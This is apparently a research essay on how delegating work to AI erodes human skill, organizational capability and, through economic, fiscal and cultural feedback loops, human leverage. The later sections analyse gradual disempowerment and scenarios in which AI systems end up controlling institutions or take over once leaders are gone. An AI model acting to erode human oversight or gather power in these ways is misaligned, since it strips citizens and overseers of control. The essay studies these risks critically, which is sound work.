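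Better AI makes the low-skill basin larger. Suppose someone with skill 0.8 delegates 20% of her work. If the AI's skill is 0.5, she does better than the AI, so she delegates less. Her skill falls slightly at first, then rises once she delegates less than about 11%. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the basin's boundary at her skill level drops to 0.2/1.8, or 11%. Her 20% is above that, so she moves toward the low-skill outcome. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never moves the boundary up, at any level of human skill.

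The paper also proves that for anyone who starts below the AI's level, the benefit of delegating ends by the time they would have caught up with the AI on their own. The proof relies on the strong assumption that people who practise get ever closer to perfect while the AI does not improve. If an AI does a task better than any person ever could, delegating it may give better work permanently. People would then depend on the AI, and the loss in this model does not measure that dependence.

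Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations, mostly in simulations. If people also learn from reading the AI's answers, skill no longer falls to zero. In the example, it would settle at 0.25 if this learning were as strong as forgetting. If people overestimate the AI, more starting points lead to low skill. Two outcomes remained in nearly every case, so the result doesn't depend on the exact formulas. But every variation keeps both links of the loop, so none of them tests whether real people adjust their delegation this way.

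### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

No study has followed skill and delegation in the same people for long enough to show that each affects the other. Huang and Vishnoi demonstrate how to estimate their model's parameters, but only on synthetic data. Eliav (2026) presents the cycle as a hypothesis in *The Cognitive Divergence* and calls it the delegation feedback loop. In this hypothesis, better AI starts the loop by leading people to delegate ever easier tasks. Eliav reviews evidence for separate parts of the loop and proposes a long-term study as future research.

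Monthly scores in the Chinese exam results fell for about six months and then levelled off, which does not look like a runaway decline. The loss measured five months after adoption also shrank, from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted. Scores may have levelled off because these students spent about 35 hours a week in class, which limited how much of their learning they could hand over to AI. Adults may not have such a limit at work.

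A proper test would measure both stocks repeatedly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving every team an AI checking tool, but in random order, so that the later teams serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. The researchers would record how much each team relied on the tool and test how well its members did without it. Comparison groups are essential because, as Heydari points out, taking AI away shows what people can do now but not what they would have learned if they had never used it.

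To test the closed loop, researchers would also have to check whether people delegated more after their skill dropped. Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against their account if early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started equally skilled, or if an estimated boundary failed to predict who kept their skill.

### Does it matter if the skill is obsolete?

People have lost skills to technology many times without much regret. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions archers, scribes and secretaries, and few drivers who use satellite navigation wish they were better with a paper map. One view is that people who delegate to AI will similarly stop doing the routine part of their work and get better at something more valuable, such as directing the AI and judging its output. Heydari also allows that delegation can reduce people's practice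 at a task while they develop skill at supervising it.

The model leaves out the possibility that people get better at supervising AI as they use it. Even in the version with two skills, both decay under delegation, though at different speeds. Adding a supervising skill that improves with use would create a new loop, and the long-run result could look much better.

The main reply is that supervising often depends on the skill that people are losing. The engineers who had used AI were worst at diagnosing errors, which supervising AI-written code requires. The accountants at AccComp likewise lost the ability to check their reports. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Communications of the ACM, argues that some skills should be "non-negotiable", including writing clearly and verifying a calculation.

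This reply is stronger for some tasks than for others. People can notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too big without being quick at long division, but they may need years of reading scans to see that an AI has missed a tumour. If people can learn to check work without having done it, the objection is right and losing the skill matters little, but if they can't, they lose the ability to oversee the AI too. The evidence so far doesn't show which case is more common.

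### What could keep people on the high-skill side?

In the model, an intervention works if it moves the boundary or moves the person. Huang and Vishnoi examine three that move the boundary.

The first is to make people quicker to delegate less when they outperform the AI. This enlarges the high-skill basin, but only for people who are already better than the AI. It would not help the woman in the example, because she never outperforms the AI.

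The second is to make delegating less attractive, such as by adding extra steps or rewarding practice. In the example, a penalty of 0.11 makes the AI only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.4. The boundary at her skill level then rises from 24% to 43%, so her 30% is safe because it is below the boundary.

The third is to penalize AI-generated work when someone detects it. Their version counts detected work as a loss of 1 − a instead of (1 − a)², which is 0.5 instead of 0.25 in the example. A detection rate of 44% would have the same effect on her as the cost of 0.11. The penalty weakens as AI improves. At an AI skill of 0.9, even certain detection adds only 0.09 to the loss.

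If the same woman first worked alone until time 0.74, her skill would reach 0.5. The boundary at that skill level is one third, so she could then start delegating 30% of her tasks and stay just below it. This is an argument for teaching people a task before giving them AI to do it with.

Changing the AI tool may also help preserve skill. In the experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who got feedback to help them judge when to ask for help did about as well on a later test without AI as people who had never had access to AI. The logic-puzzle study proposes interfaces that encourage an initial attempt or give only partial hints.

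The simplest option, which follows from the case with fixed delegation, is to limit how much people delegate. A firm that caps delegation at 30%, and makes sure people do the rest themselves, removes the low-skill outcome. With the numbers above, the woman's skill would pass the AI's even if she delegated up to the cap. She would then delegate less, and her skill would keep rising. The firm would find it hard to keep the cap in place when delegating more would improve this month's results.

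## The capability trap in organizations

Managers were giving up long-term gains for short-term results well before they had AI. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how whole organizations get stuck doing this. They spent a decade studying why so few firms manage to adopt quality programmes that work, and did more than a dozen case studies in industries from oil to telecommunications. In what they call the capability trap, pressure for output now crowds out investment in the skills and equipment needed for future output.

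In this theory, performance depends on how much time people spend working and on the organization's capability, which is roughly how much they get done per hour. Capability is a stock. Time spent on improvement, such as maintenance, training or tracing the causes of defects, builds it up after a delay, and it runs down as machines wear and procedures go out of date. When performance is lower than managers want, there is a performance gap, which they can close in two ways:

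B1, work harder: performance gap → (+) pressure to work → (+) time spent working → (+) performance → (−) performance gap

B2, work smarter: performance gap → (+) pressure to improve → (+) time spent on improvement → (+) capability → (+) performance → (−) performance gap

An hour of overtime yields an hour's worth of output. An hour spent fixing a faulty machine can improve every later hour, but only after a while, and only if the fix works. Under pressure, then, people tend to work harder. Once they have no more breaks or evenings to give up, they take the time from improvement, which creates two more loops:

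B3, shortcuts: performance gap → (+) pressure to work → (−) time spent on improvement → (−) time spent working → (+) performance → (−) performance gap

R1, reinvestment: performance gap → (+) pressure to work → (−) time spent on improvement → (+) capability → (+) performance → (−) performance gap

Skipping maintenance closes the gap immediately because the machine keeps running, but the gap reopens later as the machine breaks down more often. The reinvestment loop can also help the organization, with higher capability leaving more time for improvement, but Repenning and Sterman rarely saw that happen.

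### Why output rises before it falls

In an invented example, each member of a team spends 32 hours a week on production and 8 on improvement, and makes one unit per hour of production. Capability declines by 5% a month, and eight hours of improvement a week just offset this. The table shows weekly output per person if the team moves four hours from improvement to production, or the reverse.

| Month | Four hours moved to production | Four hours moved to improvement |
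| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 32 | 32 |
| 0 | 36 | 28 |
| 6 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
| 12 | 27.9 | 34.3 |
| 24 | 23.4 | 37.8 |

The shortcut keeps output above the old level for about five months. If the team then moves its last four hours of improvement time into production, output jumps again, to 35.6, but stays above 32 for only two months.

People could in principle foresee this, but *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) gives several reasons why they often don't. Defective products are easy to see on the factory floor, while the faults that cause them are hidden in the machinery. Production has a fairly certain yield, whereas an attempt at improvement may achieve nothing. Firms also prefer to repair defective goods because they have already spent money on them.

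The first cuts to problem-solving look safe because unsolved problems build up only when new ones appear faster than old ones are solved. Suppose a plant solves ten problems a month while six new ones appear. If it cuts back to solving seven, the number of unsolved problems still falls, only more slowly. Having seen that cut do no harm, managers may then cut back to five, and the number starts to rise.

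### Why managers blame the workers

A manager who sees low output has to decide whether the process is poor or the staff are slacking. It is easier to blame the staff, whom the manager can see, than maintenance that was skipped months ago.

Repenning and Sterman give an example in which managers pressure staff to work six more productive hours each per week. People free two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The managers see the rise in output but not the skipped training, so they overestimate the effect of the pressure by a factor of three and conclude that the workers had been holding back. When output falls months later, they think the workers are slacking off again.

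Some workers really do slack, and output would rise under pressure in that case too, so a manager can't tell from the rise which explanation is right. Workers make things worse by hiding their shortcuts. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would come out first. When managers discover the shortcuts, they have reason to distrust the staff and monitor them more closely, which takes up still more time.

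### Evidence from factories

The 2002 paper uses 64 interviews with 56 people to compare two programmes at a US carmaker's electronic components division. One programme cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one day between 1988 and 1995. The other was meant to raise product development output by 50% in two years, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had made a material difference to their work. Managers blamed the engineers for being undisciplined, while the engineers said they had never had time to take the courses or learn the new tools.

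The same executive led both programmes, so differences in leadership are an unlikely explanation. The length of the delay is a better one, since simple manufacturing processes can halve their defects in less than a year, while product development takes several years. But these two cases can only suggest a theory and can hardly test it, because the researchers chose them for being a striking success and a failure, interviewed people after both programmes had ended, and had few figures on the failure.

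In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. A team built a system dynamics model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game for staff. Plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by 20% on average, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Some of the difference may be because the plants that joined already had better managers.

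A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, as the theory predicts. Later, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 to 58 months.

### The same shortcuts with AI

An office that uses AI has its own ways of taking time from improvement.

| Shortcut | What erodes | When the loss shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff accept AI's work without checking it properly | Their ability to review it | When the AI fails or goes away |
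| Staff let AI produce code or reports and don't record the reasons for choices | Documentation | When someone has to change the work, often weeks or months later |
| Managers give AI the tasks that juniors used to learn on | The supply of future experts | When today's experts leave, often years later |

The delay for reviewing is hard to estimate, because people may lose the ability long before anyone needs it. The accounting firm in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study discovered the loss only when it dropped its software after seven years or more. Training juniors has the longest delay and differs in kind from the loop in the previous section. An organization can lose a skill even if none of its employees does, because the people who have it retire and nobody has learned it from them.

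Managers could also credit AI with time that staff saved by cutting corners. If AI saves each person two hours, and each frees another four by skipping checks and no longer teaching juniors, AI appears to have saved six, and buying more of it would look like a good idea. When errors increase, managers may blame staff for being careless. This is a conjecture based on Repenning and Sterman's theory, which they developed long before generative AI.

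### Where the comparison with a factory fails

Unlike overtime, AI gets more productive from one year to the next. In the invented team, capability at first falls by 2.5% a month after the shortcut. A tool that made every hour 2.5% more productive each month would keep output from falling, so the performance gap would stay closed and the vicious circle would not start. But nothing would prompt managers to invest in training, and capability would keep eroding while results stayed good.

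Lost expertise is also harder to measure and replace than worn machinery. A firm can measure how often a pump breaks down and buy a new one, but it can hire a new expert only if somebody has trained one.

Skills fade when people stop using them, whereas machines wear out from use. Production in a factory takes time away from improvement, but in skilled work, doing the job is much of the training. A firm that gives the job to AI therefore removes that training too, even if it never cancels a course. A manager can't protect this kind of learning just by keeping a training budget, because people have to keep doing the work to learn from it.

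### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, build a model around this conflict between using AI and practising. It follows one worker with skill S, who uses AI with an intensity, u, between 0 (never) and 1 (for everything):

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is what she produces herself. In the second part, α is what the AI contributes whoever is using it, and βS is the contribution that depends on her judgment. The term γu reduces the return as usage grows, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Her skill follows a second equation, in which M is her potential and k is the rate at which she learns and forgets:

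S' = k[M(1 − u) − S]

Skill, S, stops changing when it equals M(1 − u), where M is a person's potential skill and u is the share of her work she uses AI for. Someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill. The model makes the strong assumption that people learn nothing from the AI.

In the simplest case β is 1, so AI helps novices and experts equally, and output becomes S + αu − γu². Caosun and Aral set the learning rate at 0.3 a year, the discount rate at 0.1 (next year's output counts for about 10% less than this year's) and potential at 1. An extra unit of skill adds one unit of output a year, but it fades at a rate of 0.3 and the future counts for less, so it is worth 1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 2.5. Full use of AI would reduce the growth of skill by 0.3 a year, so the lost skill is worth 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75.

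If α is 0.75 or less, AI is not worth using. Above that, the best usage is (α − 0.75)/2γ, as long as this is below 1. Putting that usage into the long-run output, and asking when it equals the output of 1 she would have without AI, gives a second threshold at α = 1.25. Here are the results with γ at 1:

| AI's own contribution, α | Best usage | Output at first | Long-run output | Long-run skill |
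| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 or less | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.875 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.625 |

Between the thresholds, adopting AI leads to a long-run loss. With α at 1, output jumps by 11%, stays above its old level for about seven years, then settles 1.6% below it. At a discount rate of 0.1, the seven years of higher output are worth more than the small permanent loss that follows. So a decision-maker who foresees the whole path still adopts AI, and a warning about deskilling would not change her mind.

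Caosun and Aral call it a trap only when someone else chooses how much the worker uses AI and she ends up worse off, over her whole career, than if she had never used it. They give a manager who expects to stay three years a discount rate of 0.33. With α at 1, that manager would set usage at 26%. At the worker's own discount rate of 0.1, any usage above 25% leaves her worse off than no AI, so she is just inside the trap. In the long run her output is 7% below its old level, and the manager has probably left by then.

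A trap can also arise if the manager ignores the value the worker's skill has to her outside the job, such as helping her get hired elsewhere. The model treats her output as her payoff, which fits a freelancer better than someone on a fixed salary.

With β at 1, skill has no effect on how much AI she should use, so the long-run loss occurs without a feedback loop. Other values of β create one. If β is below 1, AI partly replaces skill, and less skilled workers use it more. This is the reinforcing loop from the translator example. When it is strong enough, workers split into two groups, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. If β is above 1, experts get more out of AI and use it more. A worker who loses skill then has less reason to delegate, which makes the loop balancing. The doubtful arrow from skill to delegation can therefore have either sign, depending on whether the tool replaces judgment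 or is more useful to people who have it.

Better AI can turn the loss into a gain. When α goes from 1 to 1.5, long-run output rises from 0.98 to 1.05, but skill falls from 0.875 to 0.625. In this model, "beneficial" adoption means more output, even though it can leave a worker much less able to check the AI. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that they leave out new skills people may gain from using AI. The figures come from the first version of their paper, dated April 2026, which they have since revised.

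### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

The model has only one worker, so it can't show what happens when a firm stops hiring beginners. Some firms seem to be hiring fewer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier.

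The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers have no comparable gap. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. This fits the capability trap quite well, because a firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now and keeps its experts for years.

It is much less certain that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it predates ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

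Other figures point to little or no decline. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites a spring 2026 survey in which US employers planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates, and an OECD finding that language models appear to have played a limited role in young people's difficulties. IBM announced that it would triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to ensure that it has enough senior staff in the future. A report covered in Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) found that most firms will continue to hire for entry-level jobs, though this doesn't show how many people they will hire.

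None of these figures measures apprenticeship. A firm could hire as many juniors as before and teach them less, or hire half as many and train them better. Tools can also help people learn. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' skills. To find out whether firms are losing future experts, researchers would have to follow new hires for years and test what they can do without AI.

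Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with juniors and seniors, and simulates what happens as AI gradually covers more of the work. Juniors become seniors only by practising, without help, on tasks that the AI can't do well. In the main scenario, the firm trains new seniors in 2035 at 36% of the rate before AI. Almost all of this drop comes from juniors delegating their work. Yet the firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of seniors. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9.1% by 2050.

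These dates depend on many assumed numbers, including how fast AI takes over tasks and how long seniors stay. The simulated firm needs 17–31% fewer seniors by mid-2026, but in the payroll data, employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has held steady or grown. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and firms' reluctance to let people go.

The simulation is more useful for comparing policies. If the firm gives juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't do and makes them do it unaided, they do some of it badly, so the loss in 2035 is 4.1% instead of 1.5%. But the loss in 2050 is 4.7% instead of 9.1%. The managers at Lima had to put up with higher costs for about six months before they saw results, while the managers of this firm would still be worse off after nine years.

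## Competition, public finance and culture: the loops that reduce human leverage

If a firm accepts years of lower output so that its junior staff can keep practising, rivals that delegate the same work to AI have time to undercut it. Competitive pressure like this starts the process by which, according to Kulveit and colleagues, people lose leverage over the economy, the state and culture. They argue in prose and leave most of the variables, signs and delays implicit, so anyone who turns their argument into a causal loop diagram has to choose them.

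The evidence also varies from arrow to arrow. People have observed some of them with AI or something close to it. Others are inferences from history, and some are conjecture. Most of the delays are rough guesses, because nobody has measured them.

### Rivals that have to follow

delegation → (+) cost advantage → (+) market share of firms that delegate → (+) pressure on other firms → (+) delegation

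| Link | Sign | Delay | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation → cost advantage | + | Months | Observed for some tasks |
| Cost advantage → market share | + | Years | Inferred from earlier automation |
| Market share → pressure on other firms | + | Months to years | Inferred from earlier automation |
| Pressure → delegation | + | Months | Observed in cases such as AccComp, where margins were thin |

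The loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. It can work even if no manager changes her mind about delegating. Suppose that firms that delegate produce 10% of an industry's output and grow 20% a year faster than the rest. If x is their share and g is the difference in growth rates, then x' = gx(1 − x), so their share follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%. It reaches 23% after five years, 45% after ten and 86% after twenty, only because they grow faster than the other firms.

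The result depends on g, and the most doubtful link is the one from cost advantage to market share, because errors, lawsuits or customers who prefer dealing with people could offset the savings. If g is zero, the share stays at 10%, and if g is negative, it falls. Kulveit and colleagues give no firm-level data on this link.

Firms might also delegate at the same time because AI has become cheap, whatever their rivals do. To distinguish this from competitive pressure, researchers could compare firms that have access to the same AI but face different amounts of competition. If competition matters, firms with more rivals should delegate sooner.

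Even if the loop works as described, it takes leverage only from people who sell their labour. Tom Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the owners of these firms are human. Competition may push an owner to let AI run the business unsupervised, but it gives her no reason to let the AI keep the profits. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they earn wages, people can keep making more of them until the wages barely cover running costs, or governments can tax the income. Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with most of the economic power, rather than humanity as a whole losing it.

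Defenders of the thesis reply that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives on dividends and loses her shares may have nothing to fall back on. This is a good reason to worry about owners' security, and it makes the state's behaviour more important, but it doesn't show that AI would end up with the money.

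### A state that needs its workers less

delegation → (−) labour's share of income → (+) workers' share of tax revenue → (+) attention to citizens → (+) schooling and rules that keep people in work → (−) delegation

| Link | Sign | Delay | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation → labour's share of income | − | Years | Disputed for AI |
| Labour's share of income → workers' share of tax revenue | + | About a year | Observed, and mostly arithmetic |
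| Workers' share of tax revenue → attention to citizens | + | Years to decades | Inferred from resource-rich states |
| Attention to citizens → schooling and rules that keep people in work | + | Years | Inferred from the history of public education |
| Schooling and rules → delegation | − | Years to decades | Conjectured |

This loop is also reinforcing because it has two negative links. Economists disagree about whether AI will set it off by reducing labour income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect AI to reduce demand for labour, so that the main tax burden has to shift away from labour. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks this worry is overstated and advises governments not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will fall.

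Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate how automation affects budgets with a model of the 27 EU countries, which tend to tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. Output grows by 12%, and tax revenue grows more slowly. The deficit rises by nearly 1% of output if public services keep up with demand, but falls by 1.5% if governments hold services at their present level.

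This is a much smaller change than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Unlike an oil state, a government with a growing deficit is short of money and still needs its workers to pay tax, so it has a strong reason to keep them employed. Foreign ownership makes the shortage worse. Bastani and colleagues find that when profits go to owners abroad, the deficit can rise even if services stay fixed. Countries that import their AI may never get enough revenue from it to stop needing their workers' taxes.

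A hypothetical example shows how a shortage of revenue differs from a loss of dependence. Suppose a government's only taxes are 40% on wages and 20% on profits.

| Labour's share of income | Revenue as a share of output | Workers' share of revenue | Workers' share if the tax on profits is also 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 32% | 75% | 60% |
| 30% | 26% | 46% | 30% |
| 10% | 22% | 18% | 10% |

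Raising the tax on profits to 40% keeps revenue at 40% of output however little labour earns, but it also makes workers less important to the budget. The same problem applies to taxing AI revenue, a popular remedy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes of this kind, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to pass one before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that lives on such a tax could more easily ignore its citizens. Paying the proceeds directly to citizens, under rules that are hard to change, might help, although the state would still have to follow those rules.

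### How good is the comparison with oil states?

The loop's weakest link runs from workers' share of revenue to the government's attention. It relies on the resource curse, the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

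The token-tax paper gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and services. Those two countries are better evidence that a state can provide for its citizens without letting them choose who governs. A map should therefore have separate variables for citizens' living standards and their influence, because AI revenue could raise one while lowering the other.

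Norway is a problem for the comparison because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Many of the countries that would collect large AI revenues are democracies too, so they may be more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. But Norwegians kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army after the oil was found. The thesis is about AI that does all of their jobs, and no oil state has had its people replaced in this way.

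The link also assumes that governments listen to citizens now. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions are roughly aligned with human interests. Its defenders usually argue that, despite wars and pollution, people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Critics think the claim is too generous. In a 2014 study of 1,779 US policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that when majorities disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majorities generally lost.

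If that is right, ordinary citizens have less influence to lose than the thesis suggests, but they also have less to use in resisting further losses. The thesis depends only on the weaker claim that governments treat people better because they need them, which is compatible with Gilens and Page's result.

A more direct objection is that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, argues that the remedies for disempowerment are therefore political. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians may depend on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and even tell them what the law is. Dependence on advice is not new, since ministers have long relied on civil servants who knew more than they did. The objection holds as long as voters can find out when the advice is bad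 and replace the people who follow it.

### Culture without an economic brake

AI could change what people want as well as what they can get. One loop runs through trust:

AI-made content and companionship → (+) trust in AI → (+) use of AI → (+) AI-made content and companionship

Another runs through the economic cost of bad ideas:

delegation → (−) economic cost of ideas that harm people → (−) spread of those ideas → (+) delegation

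Until now, a society whose beliefs made people ill, idle or unwilling to have children lost workers and soldiers, and tended to fall behind its neighbours. If AI does the work, a society can hold such beliefs and stay rich. Davidson rejects much of the thesis but thinks this is a great point.

| Link | Sign | Delay | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made content and companionship → trust in AI | + or − | Months to years | Conjectured |
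| Trust in AI → use of AI | + | Weeks to months | Observed with older software, as at AccComp |
| Use of AI → AI-made content and companionship | + | None | Observed |
| Delegation → economic cost of harmful ideas | − | Decades | Conjectured |
| Economic cost → spread of harmful ideas | − | Generations | Inferred from history |
| Spread of harmful ideas → delegation | + | Years | Conjectured |

Even the sign of the first arrow in the loop through trust is uncertain. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects both attachment to AI and reactance, the urge to resist something that seems to limit one's freedom. Having an AI companion may lead someone to trust AI more, while seeing a news feed fill up with AI-written articles may lead someone to trust it less. If the second response is more common, the loop has one minus sign, which makes it balancing.

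The weakest link in the other loop is the one that closes it, from harmful ideas back to more delegation, because harmful ideas don't have to favour AI. A movement against vaccines, for example, harms people without leading them to delegate more decisions. The loop works only if many of the ideas that spread once the economic brake is gone encourage people to hand over more decisions, as the belief that human judgment is an embarrassment would.

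Davidson's objection to the whole cultural argument is that people would still be the customers. AI might produce nearly everything they read and watch, but they would have the money, and content they disliked would not sell. People whom AI exploited would also visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well. Defenders of the thesis answer that culture shapes what customers want, and that even today anonymous accounts run by people with little money can influence what billionaires believe.

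Producing most of the content may not be enough to win, though. Nobody can watch more than a few hours a day, so if people like content that favours human control, a small share of the total could be all they need. The outcome would depend on what people choose when they have plenty of both kinds.

It is also hard to say when a change of taste amounts to a loss of influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, distinguish changed behaviour from disempowerment. By their definition, an AI assistant disempowers someone when she ends up with a false picture of reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically hers or acts against her own values. A person who takes up chess after talking to a chatbot has changed her behaviour without being disempowered. To test the trust loop, researchers would therefore have to study whether people keep their new opinions about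 AI after getting accurate information and time to reflect, not just count how many changed their minds.

### Links between the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. One path runs through all three:

AI firms' economic power → (+) public support for AI → (+) rules that favour AI → (+) delegation → (+) AI firms' economic power

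| Link | Sign | Delay | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic power → public support for AI | + | Months to years | Inferred from advertising and media ownership |
| Public support → rules that favour AI | + | Years, often until an election | Inferred from other policy questions |
| Economic power → rules that favour AI, through lobbying | + | Years | Inferred from other industries |
| Rules → delegation | + | Months to years | Conjectured |
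| Delegation → economic power | + | Months | Observed when firms pay for AI |

A loop like this can also work in people's favour. If the public turns against AI, governments tighten the rules, and AI firms earn less and have less to spend on lobbying and advertising. The links between the three areas have the same signs in both cases, so they don't by themselves imply that people will lose influence. Something else has to push the loop in that direction, and in the thesis this is mainly AI getting cheaper and better.

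The arrow from economic power to public support is the least certain, since companies can be rich and disliked, as oil and tobacco companies have been. Those companies still won favourable rules through lobbying, which needs no public support, so the shorter path in the table may matter more.

Davidson adds a link from competition to culture. People like to believe that what they do is right, so those who gain from handing decisions to AI may adopt beliefs that justify it, for example that AI systems deserve their own resources or that the distant future does not matter. People who reject these beliefs use AI less, start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson built this version to make the strongest case for the thesis and found it more convincing than expected.

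Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues use only feedback that makes the problem worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is partly unfair, because they start with a balancing loop, the state's need for its citizens, and explain how AI weakens it. But Jedlička is right that people can also respond to losing leverage, with strikes, protests and new laws, and none of the loops above includes this response.

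### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

The loops through jobs and taxes mainly reduce the leverage of workers and ordinary citizens. Davidson doubts that they would do the same to the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. These people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another. Davidson guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, so that AI systems do what people intend, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people taking nearly all of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

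Defenders of the thesis doubt that the people at the top have as much control as they appear to. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends it. An AI system that serves an institution could similarly leave the institution's head with a title but little power. Leaders might also accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for life and AI takes over afterwards.

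However, the British monarchy isn't a very good example of a gradual process. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II later lost his throne. The monarchy gave up power partly because its opponents had shown they could take it by force, which looks more like a takeover.

This dispute is a reason to split human leverage in the map into at least two variables, one for workers and citizens and one for owners and officials. The loops give much more support to a fall in leverage for workers and citizens than for owners and officials. If only workers and citizens lose leverage, a small group would hold power over everyone else. That would be a disaster for most people, but the remedies would differ from those needed if everyone lost leverage, because the people holding power could still be made to share it.

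### Could people stop a gradual process in time?

A slow loss of influence gives people time to notice it and react, and they could use AI to help them. Davidson takes this as a reason to leave much of the work until the problem is easier to see. The opposing view is that losing influence can damage people's ability to react, a pattern some writers call a disempowerment spiral. AccComp's accountants had a small version of this problem when they could not list the features they needed in a new system because they had lost the skill to identify them.

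The idea of a spiral adds detail to the map because the capacity to respond has several parts. People have to notice a problem and work out what to do, have the means to do it, and act together. AI could improve the first of these while damaging the others. For example, citizens might understand what was happening but no longer be able to exert pressure through strikes or tax revolts.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes such a spiral inside government. AI-run media draw attention to dramatic short-term crises, so governments spend less on preventing slower problems. Experts leave, officials become less able to question AI's recommendations, and they delegate more. In Sahoo's model, C is the government's capacity to make its own decisions and D is the share of decisions it delegates:

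next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

Sahoo tried slower and faster rates of decline and found a point of no return every time, between 8 and 50 years away. Nothing in the equation can raise capacity, so changing the rates can only change the date of the collapse, and finding one every time doesn't show that the result is robust. Even if a government delegated only a tenth of its decisions and its officials stayed in practice, capacity would halve every 86 years and eventually approach zero.

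A small change to the equation, letting hiring and training restore 5% of the missing capacity each year, makes a large difference. A government that delegated half its decisions and made the rest itself would then settle at 56% of full capacity, while one that delegated everything would settle at 23%. The lower level might still be too little to govern with, but it would leave some experts to rebuild from.

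Sahoo's historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right, because federal spending is trillions of dollars a year. Even if the dollar amounts are correct, they would show at most that crises crowd out prevention, since AI had little effect on US budgets for most of that period.

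Delegating decisions disempowers people only if they cannot recover the authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time and keep the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. On this view, delegation becomes an existential problem only when they have permanently lost every realistic way of doing so. A government could therefore safely delegate 90% of its decisions if it could still reverse them, but it could be in trouble after delegating 30% if it could not.

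### Would AI advisers help?

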